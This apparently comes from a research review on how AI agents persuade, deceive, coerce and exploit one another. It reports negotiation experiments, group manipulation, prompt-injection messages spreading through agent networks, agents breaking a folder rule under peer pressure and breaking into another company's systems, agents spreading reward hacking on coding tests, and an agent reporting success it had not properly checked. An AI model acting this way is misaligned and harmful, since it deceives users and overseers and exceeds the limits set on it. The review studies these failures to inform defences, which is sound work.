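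In one part of their study of influence between agents, Smith and colleagues tested a decision that, unlike a change of rating, could harm users. Two agents had to find an hour for a meeting between their users, and each agent saw only its own user's calendar. In one example, the influencer's user wanted to meet at 11:00, when the target's user had to prepare for an audit. The target's user wanted 13:00, when the influencer's user had to decide on a campaign launch. Only 09:00 was free for both. In all 50 pairs of calendars, each user's preferred hour was bad for the other, and exactly one hour suited both.

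Six models played the influencer against three targets. In the baseline runs, the researchers told both agents to propose their own user's preferred hour and represent that user's preferences accurately. In the other runs, they told the influencer to secure its user's preferred hour through persuasion without inventing facts, through deception, or through coercion. To coerce the target, the influencer could put a review of the target's user on the user's permanent record, or report the target for misconduct, which might lead to the target's suspension. The influencer scored 1 for its user's preferred hour, 0.5 for another acceptable hour, and 0 for an inconvenient hour or no meeting.

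| Influencer's instructions | Got its preferred hour | No meeting agreed | Influencer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |

The influencer got its preferred hour 13 times as often when told to persuade as it did under the baseline instructions, but its average score didn't rise because so many negotiations failed. In every run that ended without a meeting, the influencer never gave up its preferred hour. It did much better with deception because the target usually agreed.

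The coercion figures aren't comparable with the others because the influencer was told not to concede, suggest alternatives or argue its case, and a configuration mistake ended the negotiation after 8 messages instead of 12. All the failed coercion runs stopped at that limit, so some might otherwise have ended in a deal. It is also doubtful that threats won the preferred hours. Runs in which the influencer used threats or punishments had lower average scores than the baseline. Two of the six influencers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made a threat in only 21 of 4,461 coercion runs across the whole study. Many targets may have given in just because the influencer wouldn't concede. But influencers may also have escalated mainly against targets that were already resisting, which would make threats look less effective than they are.

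The three targets behaved very differently. In each cell, the first figure is how often the influencer got its preferred hour, and the second is how often no meeting was agreed:

| Target | Persuasion | Coercion | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1%, 62% | 13%, 83% | 53%, 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47%, 23% | 79%, 20% | 82%, 2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62%, 19% | 73%, 26% | 84%, 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever yielded to persuasion, and it offered the hour that suited both sides in 94% of the persuasion runs. But it yielded in more than half of the deception runs, so how well an agent resists argument and pressure is a poor guide to how well it resists lies.

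A target's resistance also doesn't show how well its user did. Smith and colleagues scored only the influencer, but we can score the target on the same scale. At baseline, all three targets averaged between 0.46 and 0.50. Under persuasion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the shared hour in 37% of runs and averaged about 0.19. Gemma 4 got an acceptable hour in at most 30% of runs and averaged no more than 0.15, while GPT-5.4 mini got one in at most 19% and averaged no more than 0.10. The share of runs in which the targets gave way ranged from 1% to 62%, but their average scores all fell by between about 0.31 and 0.37.

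This calculation treats a missed meeting as no better than one that displaces something important, and a user who could do without the meeting would much prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its losses also don't show that it made a mistake, because once the influencer refused the shared hour, it could only give in or have no meeting.

In another of the study's settings, two research agents worked on the same problem and read each other's posts on a forum. One agent, the influencer, had a hidden goal of drawing the other, the target, away from its assigned line of research. It could do so only through the results it posted and how it presented them. As a result, the target changed direction more often, by 21 percentage points on average. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a copy of itself, but small or undetectable with several other influencers. The influencers rarely invented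 results here, so honest posts can evidently redirect another agent. A language model judged how far the target's research had drifted, and a change of direction doesn't necessarily mean the research got worse.

### Being told to persuade and actually trying

An influencer may ignore its instructions, so Smith and colleagues report two estimates. They estimate the *effect of the instruction* by comparing all baseline runs with all runs in which the influencer was told to persuade, deceive or coerce. They estimate the *effect of an attempt* by comparing baseline runs that were free of influence with only those runs in which the influencer tried the assigned method and broke none of its rules.

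Suppose a target agent makes the choice an influencer wants in 10 of 100 baseline runs. When told to persuade the target, the influencer tries in 40 of 100 runs, and the target makes that choice in 20 of those 40. The influencer refuses to argue in the other 60, and the target makes that choice in 6 of them. The total is 26 of 100 runs, so the instruction raises the success rate by 16 percentage points. In the runs where the influencer tried, the success rate is 50%, compared with 10% at baseline, so the estimated effect of an attempt is 40 points.

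The effect of the instruction is the safer causal estimate, because the researchers decided which runs got the instruction. Estimating the effect of an attempt is less reliable because the influencer decides when to make one, and it may try mainly when the target is already wavering. Deception attempts are selected even more strictly, since they count only if the influencer made a false claim and later admitted knowing it was false. Some models admit this far more often than others, so the estimate reflects those models more. In the scheduling task, the two estimates for deception were almost the same, with the influencer's score rising by 0.28 for an attempt and 0.29 for the instruction.

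Agents instructed to persuade also often lied. Smith and colleagues also tested agents that review others' requests. Each kind of influence raised approvals overall, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The influencers in those runs were told to win approval by any means but also to stick to the documented facts, and they often followed only the first instruction. The effect of the instruction to persuade therefore isn't the effect of honest persuasion. The estimate for attempts excludes the runs with false claims.

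A model's willingness to influence others can also distort comparisons between models. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. The eight tests that gave reliable scores ranked the models very differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

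Some models refused the manipulative tasks, and scoring those refusals as zero lowered the correlation between tests by about a quarter. Leaving them out would raise the correlation to only about a third. Tests of honest argument correlated moderately with one another but tests of manipulation didn't, so the type of task seemed to matter too. A target that resists the best influencer in one test may therefore meet a more effective one in another task.

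### Pushing an agent to extremes

An influencer can also try to strengthen a view that the target already holds. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, compared this with promoting a view the target considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Both agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The target played one of 3,309 human characters, each based on one person's answers to a large American survey.

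The two agents talked for 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target, outside the conversation, how important the belief was, how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give to the cause. They also asked whether it would accept violent protest or go to war over the belief. In matched control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

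The controls allow a comparison of the two approaches:

$$\Delta = (R_U - R_C) - (P_U - P_C)$$

where $R$ is the target's answer about the important belief and $P$ its answer about the unimportant one, with $U$ for the runs with influence and $C$ for the controls. For example, if influence raises one rating from 4.0 to 4.6 and the other from 2.0 to 2.4, then Δ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Both approaches made the target's answers more extreme on all six measures, though promoting an unimportant belief had only a small effect on support for violent protest, and that effect took about ten turns to appear. Strengthening an important belief had the larger effect throughout, and the gap widened as the conversation went on. Subtracting the controls should have removed any difference that existed before the influence began, so the widening is better evidence than the initial gap.

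Seckin and colleagues also checked whether the target was just drifting towards higher numbers. They asked it about a second belief that fitted with the important one, and about the unimportant belief, which the influencer hadn't mentioned. Answers about the related belief rose along with those about the important one, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed low. This makes a general drift unlikely, but a target that agrees with anything resembling the influencer's message could produce the same pattern.

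The study's main limit is that its targets were role-playing as people. When a model in character agrees to go to war for a belief, it may be continuing the story of a person worked up by a friend, which doesn't show how the same model would act as a scheduling or buying agent. The target also committed only imaginary money and time. Sometimes it dropped the character and answered that it was an AI with no feelings or money. Removing those answers didn't change the main results, but rewording the question about war changed the results for that measure.

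The main pattern also held in two open models other than Llama 3.1 8B. The result is most relevant to agents that companies build to imitate a particular user's opinions, since these also play the part of a person. The next step would be to test whether the same conversations change what such an agent buys or signs on the user's behalf.

### When is changing one's mind a weakness?

*To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), a post on persuasion in language models, argues that "Yielding to a well-reasoned correction is a feature", while yielding to manipulative framing or persistent pressure is a vulnerability.

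How much a target should change its mind also depends on who is speaking. Suppose a target thinks a statement has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A colleague then asserts it, and this colleague is nine times as likely to make such a statement when it is true as when it is false. The odds become 9 to 4, so the target should raise its estimate to about 69%. If the colleague has been told to assert the statement whether or not it is true, the assertion alone is no evidence and the estimate should stay at 20%. Influencers in persuasion tests usually have such instructions, but a target that doesn't know this may reasonably shift. The targets in the scheduling task couldn't see the other user's calendar, so believing a false claim about it wasn't necessarily poor reasoning, though their users still lost a good time slot.

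A test can separate good judgement from firmness by presenting both false claims and true corrections. A target that gives in to every challenge accepts the falsehoods along with the corrections, while one that never changes its answer rejects both. Researchers at A*STAR, a Singapore research agency, helped develop DuET-PD, which applies misleading and corrective arguments over several rounds. GPT-4o answered 27% of difficult exam questions correctly under sustained misleading arguments.

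That seems to conflict with GPT-4o's strong resistance in *Persuade Me if You Can*. The questions there were mostly about common misconceptions, which a model may have learned to reject firmly. It is probably less sure of its answers to hard exam questions, and would have got some wrong without any influence. Persuasion also worked mainly on ambiguous cases in the earlier study of moral dilemmas. A susceptibility score may therefore depend as much on how sure the target was of its answers as on how it handles arguments.

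The evidence on newer models is mixed. DuET-PD found that newer open-source models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with whoever is talking to them. But *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, and o4-mini fits that pattern. Both findings can be true, because a newer model isn't necessarily larger or better at reasoning.

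*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested both resistance to pressure and acceptance of corrections, using 800 medical questions. When a model's first answer was wrong, the researchers gave it valid clinical evidence and checked whether it corrected itself. When the first answer was right, they applied pressure without evidence and checked whether it held firm. They compared three ways of training a model to handle persuasion:

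| Training method | Accepted valid corrections | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98% | 36% |
| PBT | 78% | 68% |
| R-FT | 60% | 90% |

The models that accepted the most corrections were the least stable under pressure. The balance between accepting corrections and staying stable also varies by test. A*STAR reports that a model trained with the DuET-PD method accepted 70% of valid corrections on the DuET-PD project's own test, compared with 98% here.

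The overall score in the medical test favours models that rarely change their answers. If it is the share of all questions handled correctly, the R-FT model failed on 10% of them. It rejected 40% of the valid corrections, so at most a quarter of its first answers can have been wrong (40% of 25% is 10%). A model with the same first answers that never changed its mind would score at least 75%, more than the PBT model, without accepting a single correction. Separate scores for accepting corrections and resisting pressure would show that failure.

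## What changes when many agents interact?

An agent's results against single counterparties are not enough to predict how it will behave in a group. It may resist one persuader but give in after seeing eight teammates give in. It may also pass a harmful message to another agent without losing anything, so a test that records only its own losses would miss the damage. Many agents also run on the same model, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them.

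### One weakness in many copies

GPT-5 lost money in 0.5% of the coffee sales described earlier. Suppose 200 firms each use a selling agent with that loss rate, each agent makes one deal, and a loss costs 40 dollars. If the failures are independent, the firms can expect one loss between them. The chance that none of them loses anything is

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

and the chance of five or more losses is less than half a percent.

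Now suppose the agents are copies of one model, and 0.5% of buyers' stories work on every copy while the rest work on none. A buyer who picks one story at random and tries it on all 200 firms will usually get nothing, but has a 0.5% chance of causing 200 losses totaling 8,000 dollars. The expected loss is still 40 dollars.

Shared weaknesses matter more once the buyer can experiment. The buyer needs 200 attempts on average to find a story that works, and can then use it on every firm. If each firm's agent had different weaknesses, the buyer would have to repeat the search for each one, making about 40,000 attempts in total.

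### Swaying a group through one member

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who knows only one member of a group can change the group's decision. In the main experiment, agents debated whether a request was harmful or safe. The attacker had a copy of one agent's model, Qwen2-7B, and searched for a string of text that would make this agent call a harmful request safe. During the search, a second copy of the model kept disagreeing with the first, so the string also had to make the agent hold its position in a debate.

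In groups of two, the attack succeeded if both agents ended up calling the request safe. When Qwen2 was paired with another Qwen2, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. Replacing the partner with Llama 3 barely lowered the rate, to 96.5%, but Llama 2 lowered it to 57.6% and Vicuna to 7.6%. A much larger Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, still went along with the attack 89.6% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then added more copies of the small Llama 3 and let the majority decide:

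| Agents in the group | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% |
| 6 | 35.4% |
| 11 | 22.2% |
| 21 | 13.9% |
| 101 | 9.4% |

In the largest group, the attack needed at least 50 other agents to side with the manipulated one, so a 9.4% success rate is still high. The string may sometimes have worked on Llama 3 directly. In two pairs that didn't include Qwen2, the same kind of attack succeeded about 4% and 6% of the time.

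Larger groups were safer here because the manipulated agent made up a smaller share of them. In another test by Liu and colleagues, a third of the agents always ran the model that the attacker knew, and the attack's success rate rose from 57.5% with three agents to 72.5% with fifteen. A firm that adds more copies of the same models to its team may therefore gain no protection.

### One agent that never changes its mind

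An attacker may not need a specially designed string. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that just keeps insisting on a wrong answer. In a press release about this work, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (idw, 2026), Abedini suggests that a company could configure its agent this way to steer a joint decision with other companies' agents.

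Abedini and colleagues borrowed a model of opinion change from the social sciences, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each agent's belief is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and it changes each round as follows:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\Bigl[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Bigr]$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s initial belief and $b_i(t)$ is its belief in round $t$. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how strongly the agent holds on to its initial belief, $\alpha$ measures how slowly it revises its current one, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention it gives to agent $j$.

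If the other agents have no lasting attachment to their initial beliefs ($\gamma = 0$), a single attacker that never changes its mind eventually converts everyone connected to it, directly or through others. Giving the attacker less attention only slows this down. If $\gamma$ is above zero, the group settles on a compromise, which depends on how much weight an agent finally gives its peers:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

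For example, if $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, then $\psi = 2/3$, so an agent's final belief is one-third its own initial belief and two-thirds what its peers believe.

Abedini and colleagues count the group as hijacked if the attacker's initial belief has more than half the weight in the group's average final belief. They compare a fully connected group with a star, in which one central agent talks to all the others and the others talk only to it. For six agents with $\psi = 2/3$, the formulas give these results:

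| Attacker's position | Attacker's weight if agents divide their attention equally | Condition for hijacking | Success in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 72% | $\psi$ above 0.4 | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 40% | Others give it over 33% of their attention | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | The centre gives it over 71% of its attention | 24% |

The last column comes from tests with six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 multiple-choice questions. The researchers instructed one agent in each group of six to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. They used only questions that the other agents all answered correctly without an attacker, and measured how many of those agents switched to a wrong answer. The weights in the table depend on the example's values for $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, so only the order of the positions can be compared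 with the experiments.

The model also helps explain the results on group size. If agents divide their attention equally, the attacker's weight falls towards zero as the group grows, unless the attacker is at the centre of a star network. If the attacker keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention, perhaps by writing more persuasively, its weight levels off above zero. Liu and colleagues' manipulated agent lost influence in the same way when it became a smaller part of the group.

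The model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs when fitted to all ten rounds. When fitted to only the first seven, it predicted the last three fairly well, accounting for 77% to 97% of the variation. The attackers in these tests followed fixed instructions, and nobody searched for better ones, so a more capable attacker might do more damage.

### Does a coordinator make a team safer?

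The results for stars suggest that a central agent is dangerous. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, found that it can also protect a team. TAMAS is a benchmark of 300 attack cases on teams of four agents with different jobs in fields such as finance and healthcare. These are the average success rates over ten models, none newer than 2025, for three ways of organising a team:

| Attack | Central coordinator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
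|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim that the request comes from an authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Harmful instruction hidden in outside material | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent sabotages the work | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Agents with similar jobs contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

A coordinator roughly halved the success of instructions hidden in outside material, perhaps because it kept the team to a plan. The coordinator made little difference when one of the team's own agents sabotaged the work. Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that the whole team depends on the coordinator. This fits Abedini and colleagues' finding that an attacker does best at the centre. A coordinator is therefore useful if outsiders are the main threat and the coordinator is hard to manipulate.

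The low figures for collusion are less reassuring than they look because the agents almost never refused to take part. They usually failed to finish the harmful task, and the benchmark could also record a failure when only one of the two colluding agents succeeded. The two most effective attacks target the user's request and could also be tried on a single agent, so their high success rates don't show that working in a team made these models more vulnerable.

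### Following the crowd

Language models also tend to conform even when nobody tries to persuade them. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models that did very well on a simple visual test when tested alone gave wrong answers when influenced by a majority. The same tendency helps very large groups of agents coordinate.

Yielding to a majority can be sensible. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and three peers who are each right 80% of the time all disagree with it. If the peers make their mistakes independently, the odds that the agent is right fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 16 to 1 against, so it should switch. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one peer, so the odds are even. An agent that counts votes without checking whether they are independent will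 give in too easily to copies.

A test by the security company Check Point shows how pressure on an agent can build as more teammates break a rule. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes an agent on a finance team that needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could follow the rule by reporting that it was stuck. Before each step, it read a board of messages that the researchers had written as if they came from ten teammates.

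The agent broke the rule less often when teammates argued for breaking it. The share of runs with a violation fell from 33% to between 9% and 17% when teammates insisted that the rule no longer applied, compared costs and benefits, or asked for a favour in return. But violations became more common when teammates promised to follow the rule and then reported that they had opened the folder. The share rose from 44% when no teammate reported breaking the promise to 98% when eight did. In a separate series, one such report raised it from 33% to 48%.

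A test with a single persuasive counterparty would have suggested that this agent was hard to influence. Its explanations wouldn't have revealed the influence either, because in more than 400 violations it never cited its teammates' behavior. The experiment used one model, and the researchers had tuned the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without pressure, so other agents may be less easily influenced. Laurmaa links the result to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote to the others, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

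Agents can also learn to cheat from records of other agents' cheating being accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), teams of coding agents worked on problems with a faulty test, under instructions not to cheat on the tests. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that in one of the experiments, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. It also reports that in networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after a single cheat was planted.

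The study suggests that agents treat an accepted solution as permission. If so, an attacker might need to get only one bad example approved. The researchers planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but some teams started cheating without a planted example. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Networks that keep running

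Most of these experiments ended after a few rounds. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, trading and sending messages for weeks. In one test, the researchers sent an agent a single message with instructions to reveal private data and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group obeyed. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their activity limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have to pay for. The test doesn't show how far the message would have spread among the platform's other agents.

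In another attack, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. One agent wrote 108 of the comments, so anyone who judged the accusation's independent support by the number of comments would have greatly overestimated it.

The researchers also exploited agents' caution. An attacker used three accounts to contact an agent about an invented audit, and each account named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents checked with those accounts and then disclosed information. Others refused, including one that said agreement among several accounts did not prove their authority.

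In some attacks, the attacker reached the target only through another agent. In one case, this go-between was asked to find out about the target and rewrote the request as a friendly set of questions. The target answered with its owner's medical schedule and other private details, which the go-between passed on. A test that pairs each attacker directly with each target can't reveal this weakness.

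*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) looked for problems that build up over time. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers interacted with six agents that ran continuously, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and lasting memories, and could edit their own instructions. One agent kept replying to emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop, a fault that would not show up in a test that ended after the first reply.

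Another agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. Over several days, that person persuaded it to delete the email containing the secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email setup, lost access to its owner's mail and reported success without properly checking that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. They set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often. They also let untrusted people contact the agents, against the software's advice, so a more careful installation would probably have had fewer problems.

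### When a group is safer than its members

A group can catch mistakes that one agent would miss. Suppose three agents each check a deal, each wrongly approves it 0.5% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the group wrongly approves the deal with probability

$$3 \times 0.005^2 \times 0.995 + 0.005^3 \approx 0.000075$$

or about once in 13,000 deals, instead of once in 200. If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at once in 200. Agents that discuss the deal before voting may also lose some of their independence, because the first to speak can influence the others.

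Groups that mix different models should make less similar errors, and Liu and colleagues' results give some support for this. When Qwen2 worked with five different models, the attack succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when it worked with five copies of Llama 3. But in pairs, Llama 3 was also the partner most easily misled, apart from another Qwen2. When Qwen2 worked in a group of three with Vicuna and Guanaco, which had both resisted well, the attack succeeded only 7.1% of the time. Choosing models that resist the attack may therefore matter more than mixing models.

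Warnings can help too, even if many agents ignore them. Suppose each agent that obeys a harmful message forwards it to one new agent. If 90% of agents obey, an average of nine agents obey before one refuses. If warnings reduce that rate to 50%, the average falls to one. But if each agent that obeys forwards the message to three others, it can keep spreading unless at least two-thirds refuse. Limits on forwarding therefore make warnings more effective.

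In the coding study, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated if the record already contained an accepted cheat. Early warnings are therefore probably more useful than late ones. Rejecting bad work also helps, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after a reviewing agent had rejected nearly every improper solution.

On Microsoft's platform, a few agents began warning others about suspicious messages without being asked. One wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research doesn't report how much the refusal rate rose, and the agents might have become warier for other reasons. The false accusation had spread through the same forum, and other agents had supported it in the same way. Shared warnings therefore protect a group only if its members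 can check them against something other than each other's opinions.

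## What makes an agent harder to exploit, and at what cost?

An agent that refuses every deal is very hard to exploit, but it is useless to its owner. A defence is worth having only if it prevents more loss than it causes and keeps working once attackers adapt. The repaired versions of KataGo beat the old attacker but then lost to new ones, so the most informative test of a defence is to train a new attacker specifically against it. Most defences proposed for language-model agents haven't been tested this way. Rules distilled from an agent's past losses have been, but only in preliminary work. A random-number tool helps only when the agent's problem is that it is predictable.

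### Reciprocity

An agent that cooperates with cooperative partners and retaliates against greedy ones can make exploitation unprofitable. Tit-for-tat does this in the prisoner's dilemma, but reciprocity is harder to teach in games with conversation and private information. Piche and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which language models played copies of themselves and each copy learned to raise its own score. Models from several open model families became greedy in all three games tested.

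One of these games, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both request a number of coins at the same time. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

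The players do best together if they are honest about their hands and give all ten coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 a round. A player that always asks for all ten gets at least five coins whatever the other does, so it averages at least (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5, the most it can guarantee itself. Ordinary training led to this greedy policy. The agents were honest about their hands but claimed every coin, so they were safe from exploitation but earned about half of what they could have.

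The same training can also produce an attacker. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to earn as much as possible from it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to pull ahead. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of considering whether the other player was lying. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

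To teach reciprocity, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method mentioned earlier. An *advantage* measures how much better an agent does after a particular action than it would on average from the same point. The researchers estimated it by playing several games with the same random hands and comparing each game's later score with the average of the others. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

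$$w_t = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

Here $A_t^1$ is the agent's own advantage from its action in round $t$, and $A_t^2$ is the other player's advantage in that round. The sum is over the agent's own earlier advantages, so it is positive if the game has been going well for the agent and negative if it has been going badly. The discount $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ scales the whole added term.

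Suppose giving up the coins leaves the agent worse off by 1 and the other player better off by 2, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1 for simplicity. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 3, the weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training encourages giving up the coins. If they add up to −3, the weight is −1 + 2 × (−3) = −7, so training discourages it. The agent learns to help the other player only when the game has gone well for the agent so far. It needs the other player's scores during training but not afterwards.

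The added term was essential. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with it averaged 2.96 points a round against copies of themselves, close to the 3 points for full cooperation, while agents trained without it averaged 1.0. Training against a mixture of current and earlier versions also mattered in a game about dividing several kinds of items, where agents trained only against their latest version became greedy.

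The greedy agents in the table below come from ordinary training on Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trained the unconditional cooperators to maximise the two players' combined score.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent with greedy agent | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
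| Advantage Alignment agent with greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |

A greedy agent earns only 0.7 more from an unconditional cooperator than it would by cooperating, but it reduces the cooperator's earnings by about 32 a round. The attacker's profit is therefore a poor measure of the harm in this game. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earns 30.0, less than the 37.1 that an unconditional cooperator earns. Against a greedy agent, the Advantage Alignment agent ends up only 1.3 below the 27.5 it could have guaranteed itself, while an unconditional cooperator ends up 10 below.

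Piche and colleagues also froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new attacker against them, using the kind of training that had produced an attacker able to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The new attacker learned to cooperate. This is much better evidence that the agents are hard to exploit than a win over old attackers would be, but the new attacker was trained with only one method, and a different method might still find a weakness.

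The training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and the averages in the table include them. If the agents from those two runs averaged 27.5 with copies of themselves, those from the other six averaged about 46. All three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3, failed, producing malformed text. Even agents trained successfully exploit pure cooperators, as the scores of 44.9 and 37.1 show. An owner may welcome the extra profit, but partners who notice may stop dealing with the agent.

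### Training on bargaining outcomes

Reciprocity works only if the two sides will deal with each other again. An agent that buys something once needs to bargain well instead. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer with rewards based on the prices it obtained. The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and a copy without this training played the seller. They bargained over 802 products from a dataset of Amazon prices.

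If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

A buyer with a budget of 100 facing a seller with a cost of 60 would score 0.375 for paying 85, 0.025 for paying 99, and 0 for walking away. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1, so the buyer quickly learned not to do it.

The buyer improved unevenly. It first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers began to walk away. It then raised its opening offers enough to keep sellers negotiating. Later it lowered its opening offers again, but by then it was better at persuading sellers and still reached a deal about 90% of the time. In one test with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon raised its offer to $56. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and bought the item for $30.

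The researchers then tested the buyer on new products, against ordinary sellers and against sellers with hostile instructions. Some sellers begged for a higher price, some insulted and threatened the buyer, and some refused nearly every offer. These are the average rewards:

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
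| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer did better than the other buyers against every kind of seller, but the sellers only had new prompts and were not trained to beat it. Even so, sellers prompted to be stubborn kept 87% of the available surplus in completed deals with the trained buyer, while ordinary sellers kept about 16%. Against stubborn sellers, the trained buyer lost about 85% of the reward it earned from ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 lost all of its reward. A seller that practised on the trained buyer might learn how many times to refuse before accepting, just as it could with the office-supplies agent.

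Hard bargaining also loses deals. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer reached an agreement 75.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the trained buyer's reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% failure rate. If 0.408 is its share in completed deals, the trained buyer averaged about 0.31 over all negotiations, compared with about 0.17 for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer would still do better on average, but a firm that urgently needs the item might prefer the buyer that fails less often.

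### Keeping track of whom to trust

An agent that meets the same parties repeatedly can also keep a record of how they behave. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this in negotiations between five parties over projects with five issues to settle. A deal needed four of the five votes. One party was a spiteful attacker in the sense used earlier, because it secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The same parties negotiated 20 times, and each carried over only a trust score for each of the others from one negotiation to the next.

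The researchers compared three ways of setting these scores. In one, the model graded the others on five fixed measures of obstruction. In another, it chose its own criteria. The third was a classical reputation formula, for which the model only had to count good and bad behaviour:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the counts of good and bad observations, with older ones counting for less. The score is 0.5 with no evidence and 0.7 with six good observations and two bad ones.

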